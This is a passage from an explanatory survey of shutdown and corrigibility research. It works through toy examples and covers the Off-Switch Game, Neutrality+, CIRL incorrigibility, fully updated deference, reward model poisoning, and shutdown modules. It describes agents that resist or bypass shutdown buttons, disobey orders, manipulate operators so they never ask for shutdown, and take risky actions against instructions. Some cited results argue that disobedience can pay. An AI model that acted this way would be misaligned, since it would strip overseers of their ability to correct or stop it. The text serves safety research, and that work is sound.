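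Thornley calls the case behind the forecast of 10 paperclips "Evidence of Power". The agent might reason that if it resisted and survived, it must be powerful and so could make many paperclips. Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. Surviving without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. And surviving after slight resistance would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after strong resistance, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, this effort raises its chance of avoiding shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

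Thornley adds that these effects will fade as the agent learns more about itself and about people, while the disadvantage of resisting will remain. But an agent that has rarely resisted shutdown has little experience of what happens afterwards, so its forecast for that case may be among its least accurate. Neutrality+ gives that forecast full weight however unlikely the case is. If the agent's world model is misspecified, more experience may not improve the forecast.

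A neutral agent can also block shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent gives up nothing to block the button, so Neutrality does not rule this out. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command

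Hudson objects that under Thornley's approach, the agent treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed even when the chance is very small. Hudson argues that the approach therefore does not ensure corrigibility and may also make the agent perform worse.

Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying a load when it receives a shutdown command that has a 99.9% chance of working. Putting the load down safely is worth 1 if the command works and 0 if it fails. Holding on to the load is worth 0 if the command works and 5 if it fails, because the robot can then finish the delivery. The average value is 0.999 for putting the load down and 0.005 for holding on. But with equal scales, Neutrality+ gives them totals of 1 and 5, so the robot holds on. It has planned for the unlikely case that the command fails, though it has not tried to avoid shutdown.

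Thornley's adjustable scales are a partial solution. If designers made utility in the longer life count for a hundredth as much, holding on would score only 0.05. But the scales depend on running time and do not change when a command arrives, so the robot would also neglect long-term work when nobody was about to stop it.

Giving long lives more weight to encourage such work brings back the coin problem. Suppose the long life has a weight of 0.9 and the short life 0.1. Watching the coin is worth 5 in either life, so its total is 5. If the arm nearly always works and people rarely press the button themselves, building it is worth almost 0 in the short life and 10 in the long one, for a total of about 9. The agent will build the arm unless doing so reduces that total by more than about 4 units.

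The agent also cannot safely round tiny chances to zero. A POST agent has preferences only between actions that could lead to the same set of running times. If it rounds away the chance that it keeps running after allowing shutdown, but not the chance that it keeps running after resisting, it has no preference between allowing and resisting, and may resist at random. An agent that estimates probabilities by simulating 1,000 possible futures could easily make this mistake, because it would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an outcome whose true probability is 1 in 10,000.

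### Poor preparation for being stopped

An agent that plans as if it will never stop has no reason to prepare for stopping. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but their Theorem 6 shows that it won't give up even the smallest part of its ordinary goal to do this, however bad an unsafe shutdown would be.

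Suppose the code for a safe halt takes 1 unit of work and prevents an accident worth −1,000 under the agent's shutdown goal. The agent leaves the code out even if it forecasts a 50% chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, because the correcting term would rise by 1,000 and cancel the loss from the accident.

Holtman's agent has a similar weakness. In the planning world it can always return to a crane it has left holding a load, but in the real world someone may stop it first. Holtman's basic design does nothing after someone presses the stop button, though Holtman suggests that a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown routine. That would help only if the agent could still lower the load safely when the routine began.

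The agent may also fail to look after the equipment that people use to control it. In Holtman's design with an input terminal, the agent has no reason to influence the signal from the terminal, but it might still take the terminal apart and turn the metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and providing scrap metal closer to the factory. This works only if the agent correctly predicts that the nearby scrap takes less effort to use.

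A Neutrality+ agent prepares better, because it counts what will happen if it stops early. Suppose there are two possible running times, and stopping early without safe-halt code causes an accident that loses 1,000 units of value. Writing the code prevents the accident but loses the agent 1 unit at each running time. It therefore raises the agent's total across both running times by 998, however unlikely an early stop is. This result requires the agent's own preferences to count the accident as a loss.

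But the same agent won't take care to avoid being stopped. Suppose the warehouse robot can drive carefully, delivering 10 boxes by noon and 40 by evening, or speed through the morning, delivering 12 by noon and 42 by evening. Speeding raises the chance that staff will stop it at noon from 1% to 99%. On average, the robot delivers about 40 boxes if it drives carefully and 12 if it speeds. By Thornley's definition of Neutrality, it speeds anyway, because it then delivers two more boxes whether or not staff stop it at noon. Staff can shut it down at noon and change its goal so that speeding counts against it, but by then it has already spent the morning speeding around them.

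## Deference from uncertainty about what people want

Payments and neutrality can leave an agent with no reason to resist shutdown, but they don't give it a reason to want its off switch to work. An agent could have such a reason if it aims to do what a person wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the person to know. It would then treat being stopped as evidence that its plan was bad.

### Why waiting is at least as good as acting

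*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game with one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; it can switch itself off; or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The robot and the person both want the best result for the person, but only the person knows $U$.

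Suppose the warehouse robot is about to throw out some old boxes. Throwing them out is worth 10 to its supervisor if they hold rubbish and −30 if they hold stock. The robot can't tell which they hold, and each is equally likely. Throwing them out is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the supervisor lets it throw out rubbish and stops it from throwing out stock, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average.

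A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting can therefore never be worse than acting or switching off, as long as it is free. By Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1, waiting beats the better of those two options by

$$\min\{\,P(U>0)\cdot E[U\mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\cdot E[-U\mid U<0]\,\}.$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the box example, the terms are 5 and 15, so the robot gains 5 by waiting.

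The agent gains from waiting only because the person's decision carries information about what the action is worth. If the person pressed the switch at random, the press would carry no such information, and waiting could never be better than the better of acting and switching off.

The robot's probabilities can be badly wrong without changing its choice. Suppose it puts the chance of stock at 1% when the true figure is 50%. It expects 9.6 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, so it waits, and the supervisor stops it half the time. It would also wait if it put the chance at one in a million, and would be indifferent only at exactly zero. But at 1% the robot expects to gain only 0.3 by waiting, so any penalty for waiting larger than that would make it act instead.

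### When asking has a cost

Suppose asking lowers the result by 0.5, because the supervisor has to stop work to look at the boxes. The robot that puts the chance of stock at 1% now expects 9.4 from asking and 9.6 from acting, so it acts. The true expected result of acting is −10, compared with 4.5 for asking.

Write $h$ for the robot's probability of harm, $L$ for the size of the harm and $c$ for the cost of asking. The robot prefers asking to acting when $hL > c$, so the lowest probability at which it asks is

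$$h = \frac{c}{L} = \frac{0.5}{30} \approx 1.7\%.$$

| Robot's probability of harm | Gain it expects from asking instead of acting, if asking is free | Same gain if asking costs 0.5 | True expected result if asking costs 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 15 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.3 | −0.2 | −10 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.5 | −10 |

An estimate of 2% is far too low but does no damage, while a slightly lower estimate of 1% loses 14.5 units. Overestimates are less dangerous. A robot that puts the chance of stock above 95% switches itself off without asking, which loses the 4.5 units but destroys nothing.

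*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form. In its model, the robot knows that an action is dangerous but not whether the person would mind the consequences. If the two have agreed on what a question means, the robot should ask when its probability that the person would mind is greater than the cost of asking divided by the difference between the harm and the person's cost of stepping in.

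Designers could make the robot less confident so that it asks more often, but the extra questions can lose more value than they save. Suppose designers never let the robot's estimate of the chance of harm fall below 2%, and it handles 1,000 jobs on which the true chance is 0.1%. Its questions use up 500 units to avoid an average loss of 30. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justified strengthened its reason to wait but lowered the value it produced. That value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

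Repeated work can also make asking more worthwhile. Suppose 100 shelves hold boxes from one delivery, so the boxes are either all rubbish or all stock, and the robot won't discover a mistake until its shift ends. At a 1% chance of stock, asking once about the whole delivery lowers the robot's payoff by 0.5 but avoids an average loss of 0.01 × 100 × 30 = 30. The robot will therefore ask, although it wouldn't for a single shelf, where the average loss is only 0.3.

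When the robot has several jobs to do, though, a stop signal can be ambiguous. If the supervisor can save the boxes only by switching the robot off for the day, the robot can conclude that she objects to what it is doing with the boxes but not to the sweeping it planned to do next. It then expects to do more good by staying on. Giving the supervisor a separate way to say "leave those boxes" removes this reason to ignore the switch, because she would then use the switch only if she wanted all work to stop. The robot still has to interpret her choice correctly.

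### Supervisors who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear objective, and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a mistake. They prove that when a robot is certain what an action is worth, deferring to a person is its best choice only if that person is perfectly rational.

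For less certain robots, they assume that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The gain from waiting is then

$$\sigma^2\cdot s - |\mu|\cdot P(\text{correction}),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. An overconfident robot uses too small a $\sigma^2$, so it sees less to gain from waiting than there really is.

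Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any belief and any pattern of human error. Five numbers then settle the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Acting beats asking when

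$$P(\text{good})\cdot P(\text{stop}\mid\text{good})\cdot \text{gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad})\cdot P(\text{stop}\mid\text{bad})\cdot \text{harm}.$$

The left side is the benefit lost when the person stops good actions, and the right side is the harm avoided when the person stops bad ones. (Their Corollary 10 misprints the condition, but this version follows from their definitions.)

Suppose again that there is no penalty for asking, but the supervisor gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A robot that correctly puts the chance of stock at 50% expects 3 from asking and still asks. A robot that puts it at 1% expects 8.9 from asking and 9.6 from acting, so it acts, and because the true chance is 50%, its true expected result is −10. It would ask only if it put the chance of stock above 3.6%. A fallible supervisor has the same effect as a penalty for asking, because the robot expects to lose good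 work to mistaken stops.

The robot may also misjudge how often the supervisor is wrong. If it correctly puts the chance of stock at 50%, it asks her as long as it estimates that she is wrong less than 25% of the time, and otherwise switches itself off. If it wrongly puts the chance of stock at 1%, it acts without asking once it estimates that she is wrong more than about 3% of the time. The robot can also overrate her. If it has the 50% chance right but assumes she is never wrong, when she is actually wrong 40% of the time, it keeps asking and gets −3 on average, because she often lets it throw out stock.

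*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related model, in which a robot receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person isn't, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, provided that its model of the person is right.

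That best robot averages over all the preferences the person might have, and its choices can change if it misjudges how rational the person is. Milli and colleagues find that a simpler robot, which picks the single set of preferences that makes the person's orders most likely, avoids this problem. If it misjudges the person's rationality, its estimates of how much the person cares all grow or shrink by the same factor, so it still ranks its actions in the same order. It also obeys the person's first order whenever the best robot would. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should lean towards obedience while models of people are unreliable.

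### When the robot knows things the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that the robot does not always do better by asking a perfectly rational person, even when asking carries no penalty.

In one example, an assistant has code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

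| Computer | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. Their average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

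They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the two now earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. The assistant bypasses the person half the time, although both want the same outcome and neither makes a mistake.

Garber and colleagues assume that the assistant reads the code correctly. The effect of misreading it is a simple calculation from their table. Keep the person's policy fixed, and suppose the assistant mistakes each type of code for the other at rate $e$. Mistaking legacy code for modern loses 1.5 on average, because the assistant waits when it should have run the code. Mistaking modern code for legacy loses 2.5, because it runs code that the person would have stopped on version 1.0. The two types are equally common, so the average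 earnings are

$$1.75 - \frac{1.5e + 2.5e}{2} = 1.75 - 2e.$$

Always waiting still earns 1, which is better when $e$ is above 37.5%. An assistant that knew its error rate was that high would switch to waiting on its own, so the loss comes from not knowing the error rate. If the assistant misreads half of all code but believes it misreads 5%, it expects to earn 1.65 but earns 0.75.

Small errors lower the average much less here than in the example with the boxes, by only 0.02 per percentage point. But the average doesn't show how often the computer crashes. An assistant that always waits never causes a crash by running modern code on version 1.0, while one that misreads 10% of code and runs whatever looks like legacy code will crash the computer 2.5% of the time.

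Always waiting is among the best policies if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues show that telling the person only a little more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the full version number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Average earnings rise from 1 to 1.33, but a designer who measured safety by how often the assistant asked would conclude that it had become less safe.

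Tong describes a case where a robot knows about a danger but doesn't ask the operator before acting. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a rack will collapse if it grabs an item from the top shelf. Grabbing the item is worth −840 to the operator if the rack collapses and 430 if the rack is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of collapse, so she expects 49 from going ahead and would approve if asked. In Tong's game the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot correctly predicts that she would approve, so it goes ahead without asking and the rack collapses.

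The problem disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, because she will then stop it whenever it asks. The robot also has to predict that she will respond this way. If it wrongly expects her to approve the job, it again has no reason to ask.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

An agent defers in these games because it can learn from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, use that source to learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

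If the warehouse robot can look inside the boxes, for instance, it expects to get the full 5 units without its supervisor. If it misreads the contents 20% of the time but thinks it never does, it gets only 1.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls the general version of this problem *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong but is still unsure about the other two. By its own measure, its best option is to stay on, find out which of the two people want, and make that, even though letting people take over may be better than guessing. If people want neither, what the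 AI learns about them won't make it defer to them.

An agent can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent's caution comes from the information it expects to gain. If it expects no observation to change its beliefs, it acts on the average of the goals it considers possible. Suppose the warehouse robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the boxes are stock and that its supervisor can't tell either. Throwing the boxes out has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the robot throws them out. If the supervisor does know, and the robot's 20% is accurate, asking would have had an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

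Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, disputes MIRI's argument in an exchange reproduced by Astral Codex Ten. He says the AI in the paperclip story could become certain of something so wrong only if it had ruled out the truth from the start. An agent that hasn't done so will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It should also ask people before staying on to observe, unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that if the agent's final goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than they would on their own.

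Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, answers that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. The agent can also predict when this will happen and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people can now write down would end up far from what they value. A perfect rule would produce an agent that nobody needed to switch off, but that agent still wouldn't let people switch it off. A commenter on the LessWrong post calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible" and finds that acceptable if the learning works.

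The example with the boxes supports part of each side's case. The robot that put the chance of stock at 1% was not certain, and it stopped asking because the answer no longer seemed worth 0.5. But an agent that has stopped asking can still respond to people who object. Suppose it is 99.99% sure that the boxes are rubbish. It thinks a supervisor would always stop it from throwing out stock, and would mistakenly stop it 0.1% of the time when the boxes are rubbish. After one supervisor presses the switch, it puts the chance of stock at about 9%, so it still prefers to carry on. If a second supervisor independently does the same, the chance rises to about 99% and the agent stops.

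This works only if the objections arrive before the damage is done and the agent treats them as independent. It also fails if the agent gave the truth zero probability, because then no number of presses would change its estimate. Astral Codex Ten describes the central disagreement as whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human wants that people cannot correct.

Even an agent that knows exactly what people want might have a reason to keep its off switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that human oversight has only downsides for an agent that treats its goal as settled, because people might use oversight to change or end the goal. But the paper's definition of "settled" also requires the agent to think that oversight won't correct its mistakes in pursuing the goal. A robot that is certain its supervisor wants the rubbish gone may still want her to be able to stop it,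 in case it has gone to the wrong shelf.

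## Wrong reward models and the hard-wired override

The off-switch theorem covers an agent that is unsure what people want but whose list of possibilities includes the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies agents whose list omits the truth because a programmer made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's goal from what the person does.

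### An order that the agent cannot learn from

In Carey's basic game, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, and they tell the agent which action to take before it chooses.

The agent has a 90% chance of having this correct reward function and a 10% chance of having one with a sign error, which gives the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54. The agent is certain that whichever function it has is correct, and is unsure only about θ.

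An agent with the correct reward function follows the order because the order indicates the probable value of θ. The faulty agent's reward function ranks the risky action above the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1. The order can change only the agent's estimate of θ, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person says.

This does harm only when θ is 1, which happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of games. Even if the person always gives the best order, the average value of the game is

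$$0.5\times 2 + 0.45\times 1 - 0.05\times 50 = -1.05.$$

The person would therefore be better off not using the agent. Letting the person order a shutdown after the agent has started the risky action doesn't help. Shutdown is worth 0, and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order.

A slightly longer list of possible values of θ could have prevented this. Suppose the faulty agent gave a 1% chance to θ = −1, for which its function gives the correct loss of 50, and split the rest evenly between 0 and 1. If it thought people ordered shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time, a shutdown order would raise the probability it gave to θ = −1 to about 67%, and it would shut down.

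### Reversed rewards in trained models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that occurred while researchers were training a language model on people's ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward and also of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the output stayed fluent. Raters correctly gave sexually explicit text very low ratings, as instructed, but the flipped sign turned these into high rewards, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord that would let any rater halt the training.

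Bad data can have a similar effect. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that scores possible answers. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, marking the harmful answer in each pair as better. Before this training, one of the two never preferred the harmful answer in the paper's tests of advice. After the medical training, it did so for 86% of pairs in seven other fields, such as law and home safety. After the financial training, the figure was 97%. Its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 5 points, so a developer who relied on that test could easily have missed the reversal.

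The reversal was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the altered models preferred the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs. Puri and Prakash also mislabelled every pair on purpose, whereas ordinary mistakes are scattered. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes flipped preferences as ubiquitous in rating data. However, scattered flips reverse what a model learns only where they outnumber the correct ratings. That could still happen on particular topics, because the chance of a flip varies from one pair of answers to another.

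More data does not fix a reward model that can't represent the true reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for any learning method, there is some true reward for which the expected loss includes a term that grows with the square root of the model's approximation error. This term does not shrink as data accumulates, though another part of the loss does. A method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's feedback to change the reward function itself, which an order to Carey's agent cannot do. Its analysis assumes a linear reward model, so it offers no guarantee if the true reward doesn't fit that model.

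### Overrides and ways around them

Carey next tries a series of repairs. In every version, shutdown is worth 0 to the person.

| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does when θ = 1 | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---:|
| Agent can ignore the shutdown order | Carries on | Negative |
| Hard-wired override | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Override, with a way around the button | Goes around | Negative |
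| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the working agent | 0 |
| Indifference payment, going around costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Indifference payment, going around gains a little | Goes around | Negative |

The hard-wired override forces the agent to shut down when the person orders it, whatever the agent's reward function is. The person first asks for the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the agent reaches the button. A working agent takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one earns 0. The average is 0.9.

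The override works here partly because the faulty agent wrongly predicts what the person will do. It rates the risky action as good for every value of θ, so it expects the person to agree and proceeds to the only point where the person can stop it.

If the agent can bypass the button without a penalty, it does, because it believes that people occasionally give random orders. Carey sets the chance of a random order below 1%. The faulty agent values the risky action at 28 on average, so it expects to gain less than 0.28 by bypassing the button, but the person loses 50 when θ is 1. A small penalty for bypassing the button would deter this agent, but not a faulty agent that predicted people correctly. That agent would expect the person to stop it half the time, in exactly the cases where it expected to gain 54, so it would expect to gain 27 on average by bypassing the button.

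Hudson found the same problem after training agents in a small grid world with a direct path and a detour to a button that disabled the shutdown signal. The signal came 90% of the time unless the agent had pushed the button. When Hudson forced agents to accept the signal, they pushed the button in 80% of 64 training runs. Agents that could refuse the signal never pushed the button and usually refused the signal instead. In a version with a second, unofficial shutdown tile, the figures were 63% and 11%. Hudson had already trained all the agents on routes that included the buttons, so the results show that agents will use a way around an override, but not that they would have discovered it unaided.

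Rewarding shutdown creates a different problem. To make the faulty agent stop, Carey's designers would have to offer more than the 28 it expects on average from continuing, and they could not work out that figure without knowing about the error. A reward that large also makes the working agent shut down, so it does nothing useful. In another of Hudson's grid worlds, agents that earned a large reward for accepting a change of goal often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after fruit that would trigger the change.

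In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to turn this into an advantage by making shutdown the AI's main goal and the shutdown button hard to reach. The AI starts in a deliberately weak enclosure with the button just outside, and both sit inside a much stronger enclosure. The AI works on a secondary task while it can't get out, but if it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, it should break out of the weak enclosure and press the button. One escape route could lead to a website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, so gaining free access to the web would also end the AI's run.

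An error in the secondary goal would then do little harm once the AI could reach the button. But designers would have to predict every dangerous ability and provide an easier way to shut down for each. Conitzer's informal proof also assumes that abilities do not jump suddenly, that the AI pursues shutdown, and that people stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law should govern AI agents, argues that no engineer can ensure that people will stop.

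Carey's version of utility indifference bases the compensating reward on what the agent would expect from carrying on after reaching the button. Any small loss or gain then decides whether the agent interferes, as with Holtman's car-factory agent. Carey suggests that an agent might gain, for example, by finding another use for the button's hardware. By the faulty agent's calculation, a gain of 0.01 would be enough to make it go around the button.

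Carey also considers continuously adjusting the agent's reward so that shutting down is always exactly as good as its best alternative. The agent would then be indifferent, and nothing would determine which option it chose. If the person broke every tie, the agent would have to wait for instructions whenever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

### A check based on the agent's own predictions

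An agent could instead look for signs that its model is wrong and obey if it finds them. Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They define its *autonomy advantage* as the average value it gains over a robot that always obeys. The advantage is zero for a robot that always obeys, and can be positive or negative for one that sometimes disobeys.

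Milli and colleagues simulate a person whose preferences depend on ten features of each action. A robot that also considers irrelevant features obeys more often than it would with the right list, and in the long run it still gains the greatest possible advantage. A robot that lacks some of the features obeys too rarely, and its advantage can be negative. The researchers therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

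Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short, a medium or a long route, and its supervisor sends it by the medium one because there is broken glass on the other two. If the robot compares routes only by length, it can represent a preference for shorter routes or for longer ones, but neither makes the medium route best. It will treat the order as a mistake and drive over the glass.

Milli and colleagues' check looks for orders of this kind. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question and, for each one, works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot that picks the preferences that best explain its orders should nearly always obey a single order, unless none of the preferences it can consider explain that order. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that its list of features is incomplete and obeys from then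 on. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the check than without it, and robots with the full list did equally well either way.

The check would also catch Carey's sign error if the game were repeated with the same θ. When θ is 1, the person keeps asking for the safe action, but that action is not best under any value of θ the faulty agent considers.

But Carey describes an error that the check can't catch. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as a single action and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, the robot predicts that the person will choose this combined action and counts every prediction as correct. It then starts acting on its own and performs the bad action for as long as it runs. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

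The check fails because the robot compares its predictions with its own description of what the person did, and both contain the same error. This kind of agreement helps with indifference payments, since a false belief cancels out when the agent uses it on both sides of the calculation. Here it hides the fault from the robot, though someone watching from outside would see it at once.

### A small verified shutdown module

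Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on the agent having the right reward function, the right beliefs or even the right list of actions. Carey instead proposes a small module that checks for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Its code should be simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's argument, presents the module as an extra safeguard that designers need even if the agent learns its goal.

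Carey sets three conditions. The module must be able to override the agent's actions. The agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Both of these conditions should hold even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

Once a command reaches the module, the agent doesn't have to work out what the command implies about people's wishes, forecast what would happen if it carried on, or judge whether the person is making a mistake. The sign error and the merged actions could not affect the module, as long as it used none of the faulty code.

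But verifying the code establishes only the first condition. The agent's incentives depend on its goals and forecasts, which the module doesn't control. Suppose designers add a bonus of 0.2 for keeping the module. If the agent expects to gain 0.1 by using the module's hardware for something else, it leaves the module alone, but if it wrongly expects to gain 0.5, it takes the module apart. And if the bonus passes through the reward code that contains the sign error, it becomes a penalty of 0.2. The incentive therefore needs protection from the same errors as the override.

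The agent also has to know which of its actions would damage the module. The household robot that unplugs its router could have a perfectly verified shutdown module and still never receive the shutdown command. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe systems that meet all three conditions within the CIRL framework, but does not describe one.

*The Law of Stop* recommends relying less on the agent and more on permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and on external controls that work without the system's cooperation. For example, a warehouse could keep its chemical store locked until a supervisor approved each visit. The lock would protect the store even if the robot's reward function were wrong, but only because somebody had predicted that the store would be dangerous.

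### What people still have to notice

A working override is only useful if people know when to use it. Carey and Everitt separate this requirement from two others:

- *Obedience* means that the agent, along with any agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- *Vigilance* means that the person asks whenever, given what they can see, letting the agent continue would be worse on average than shutting it down.
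- *Caution* means that shutting the agent down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

Together, these guarantee that using the agent is worth at least 0 to the person on average. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

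Without caution, an agent could obey perfectly and still avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. If the warehouse robot arranged the stock so that only it could find anything, a vigilant supervisor might never ask it to stop.

A shutdown module can provide obedience, as long as it stays in place and its command covers any agents that the first one has created. It can't provide vigilance. In Carey's game with the hard-wired override, suppose the person fails to order the shutdown in a fraction $m$ of the games with a faulty agent. Half of these lapses gain 2 and half lose 50, so the average value falls from 0.9 to

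$$0.9 - 0.1\times 24\,m = 0.9 - 2.4\,m.$$

The game is still worth playing if the person misses fewer than 37.5% of faulty agents. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, they could miss only about 0.36%.

The agent may also cause the lapses. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent with an indifference payment can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to ask for shutdown even when they want it. The agent follows every instruction it receives, but it manipulates the operator because it plans as if they won't ask it to stop, and manipulation raises its reward in that case. The operator gets −0.25 on average, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

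Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that guarantees all three properties whenever any plan can satisfy them. It picks the plan that best achieves the agent's own goal, but only from plans that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. To apply it directly, designers would need the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is actually good for the person. If they had that function, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown order.

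Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations that don't require complete knowledge of what people value. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or the agent could describe its consequences in detail. To encourage caution, designers could favour actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one. The agent's mistakes could also affect these methods. If the agent with the sign error described its own plan, it might report its actions accurately but still call a loss of 50 a gain of 54.

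## Agents that misjudge changes to themselves

A verified shutdown module protects people only while the agent leaves it in place. An agent that can edit its own software might remove the module because it expects to do better without it, or break it with an update whose effects it didn't foresee. Both failures depend on self-prediction, meaning the agent's forecast of how it will behave after the change.

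### Three ways to value a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can change itself at every step. The change may be deliberate, as when a robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, or accidental, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. In the model, each action includes both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will follow at the next step. The agent can also replace its utility function, and it then follows whatever policy is best under the new one.

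The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, and later units count for less. With a *discount factor* $\gamma$ of 0.9, a unit counts 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. The agent can expect a total of at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

A *realistic* agent values an action that selects the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ at

$$E\big[\,u_t + \gamma\, V_t(\pi_{t+1})\,\big].$$

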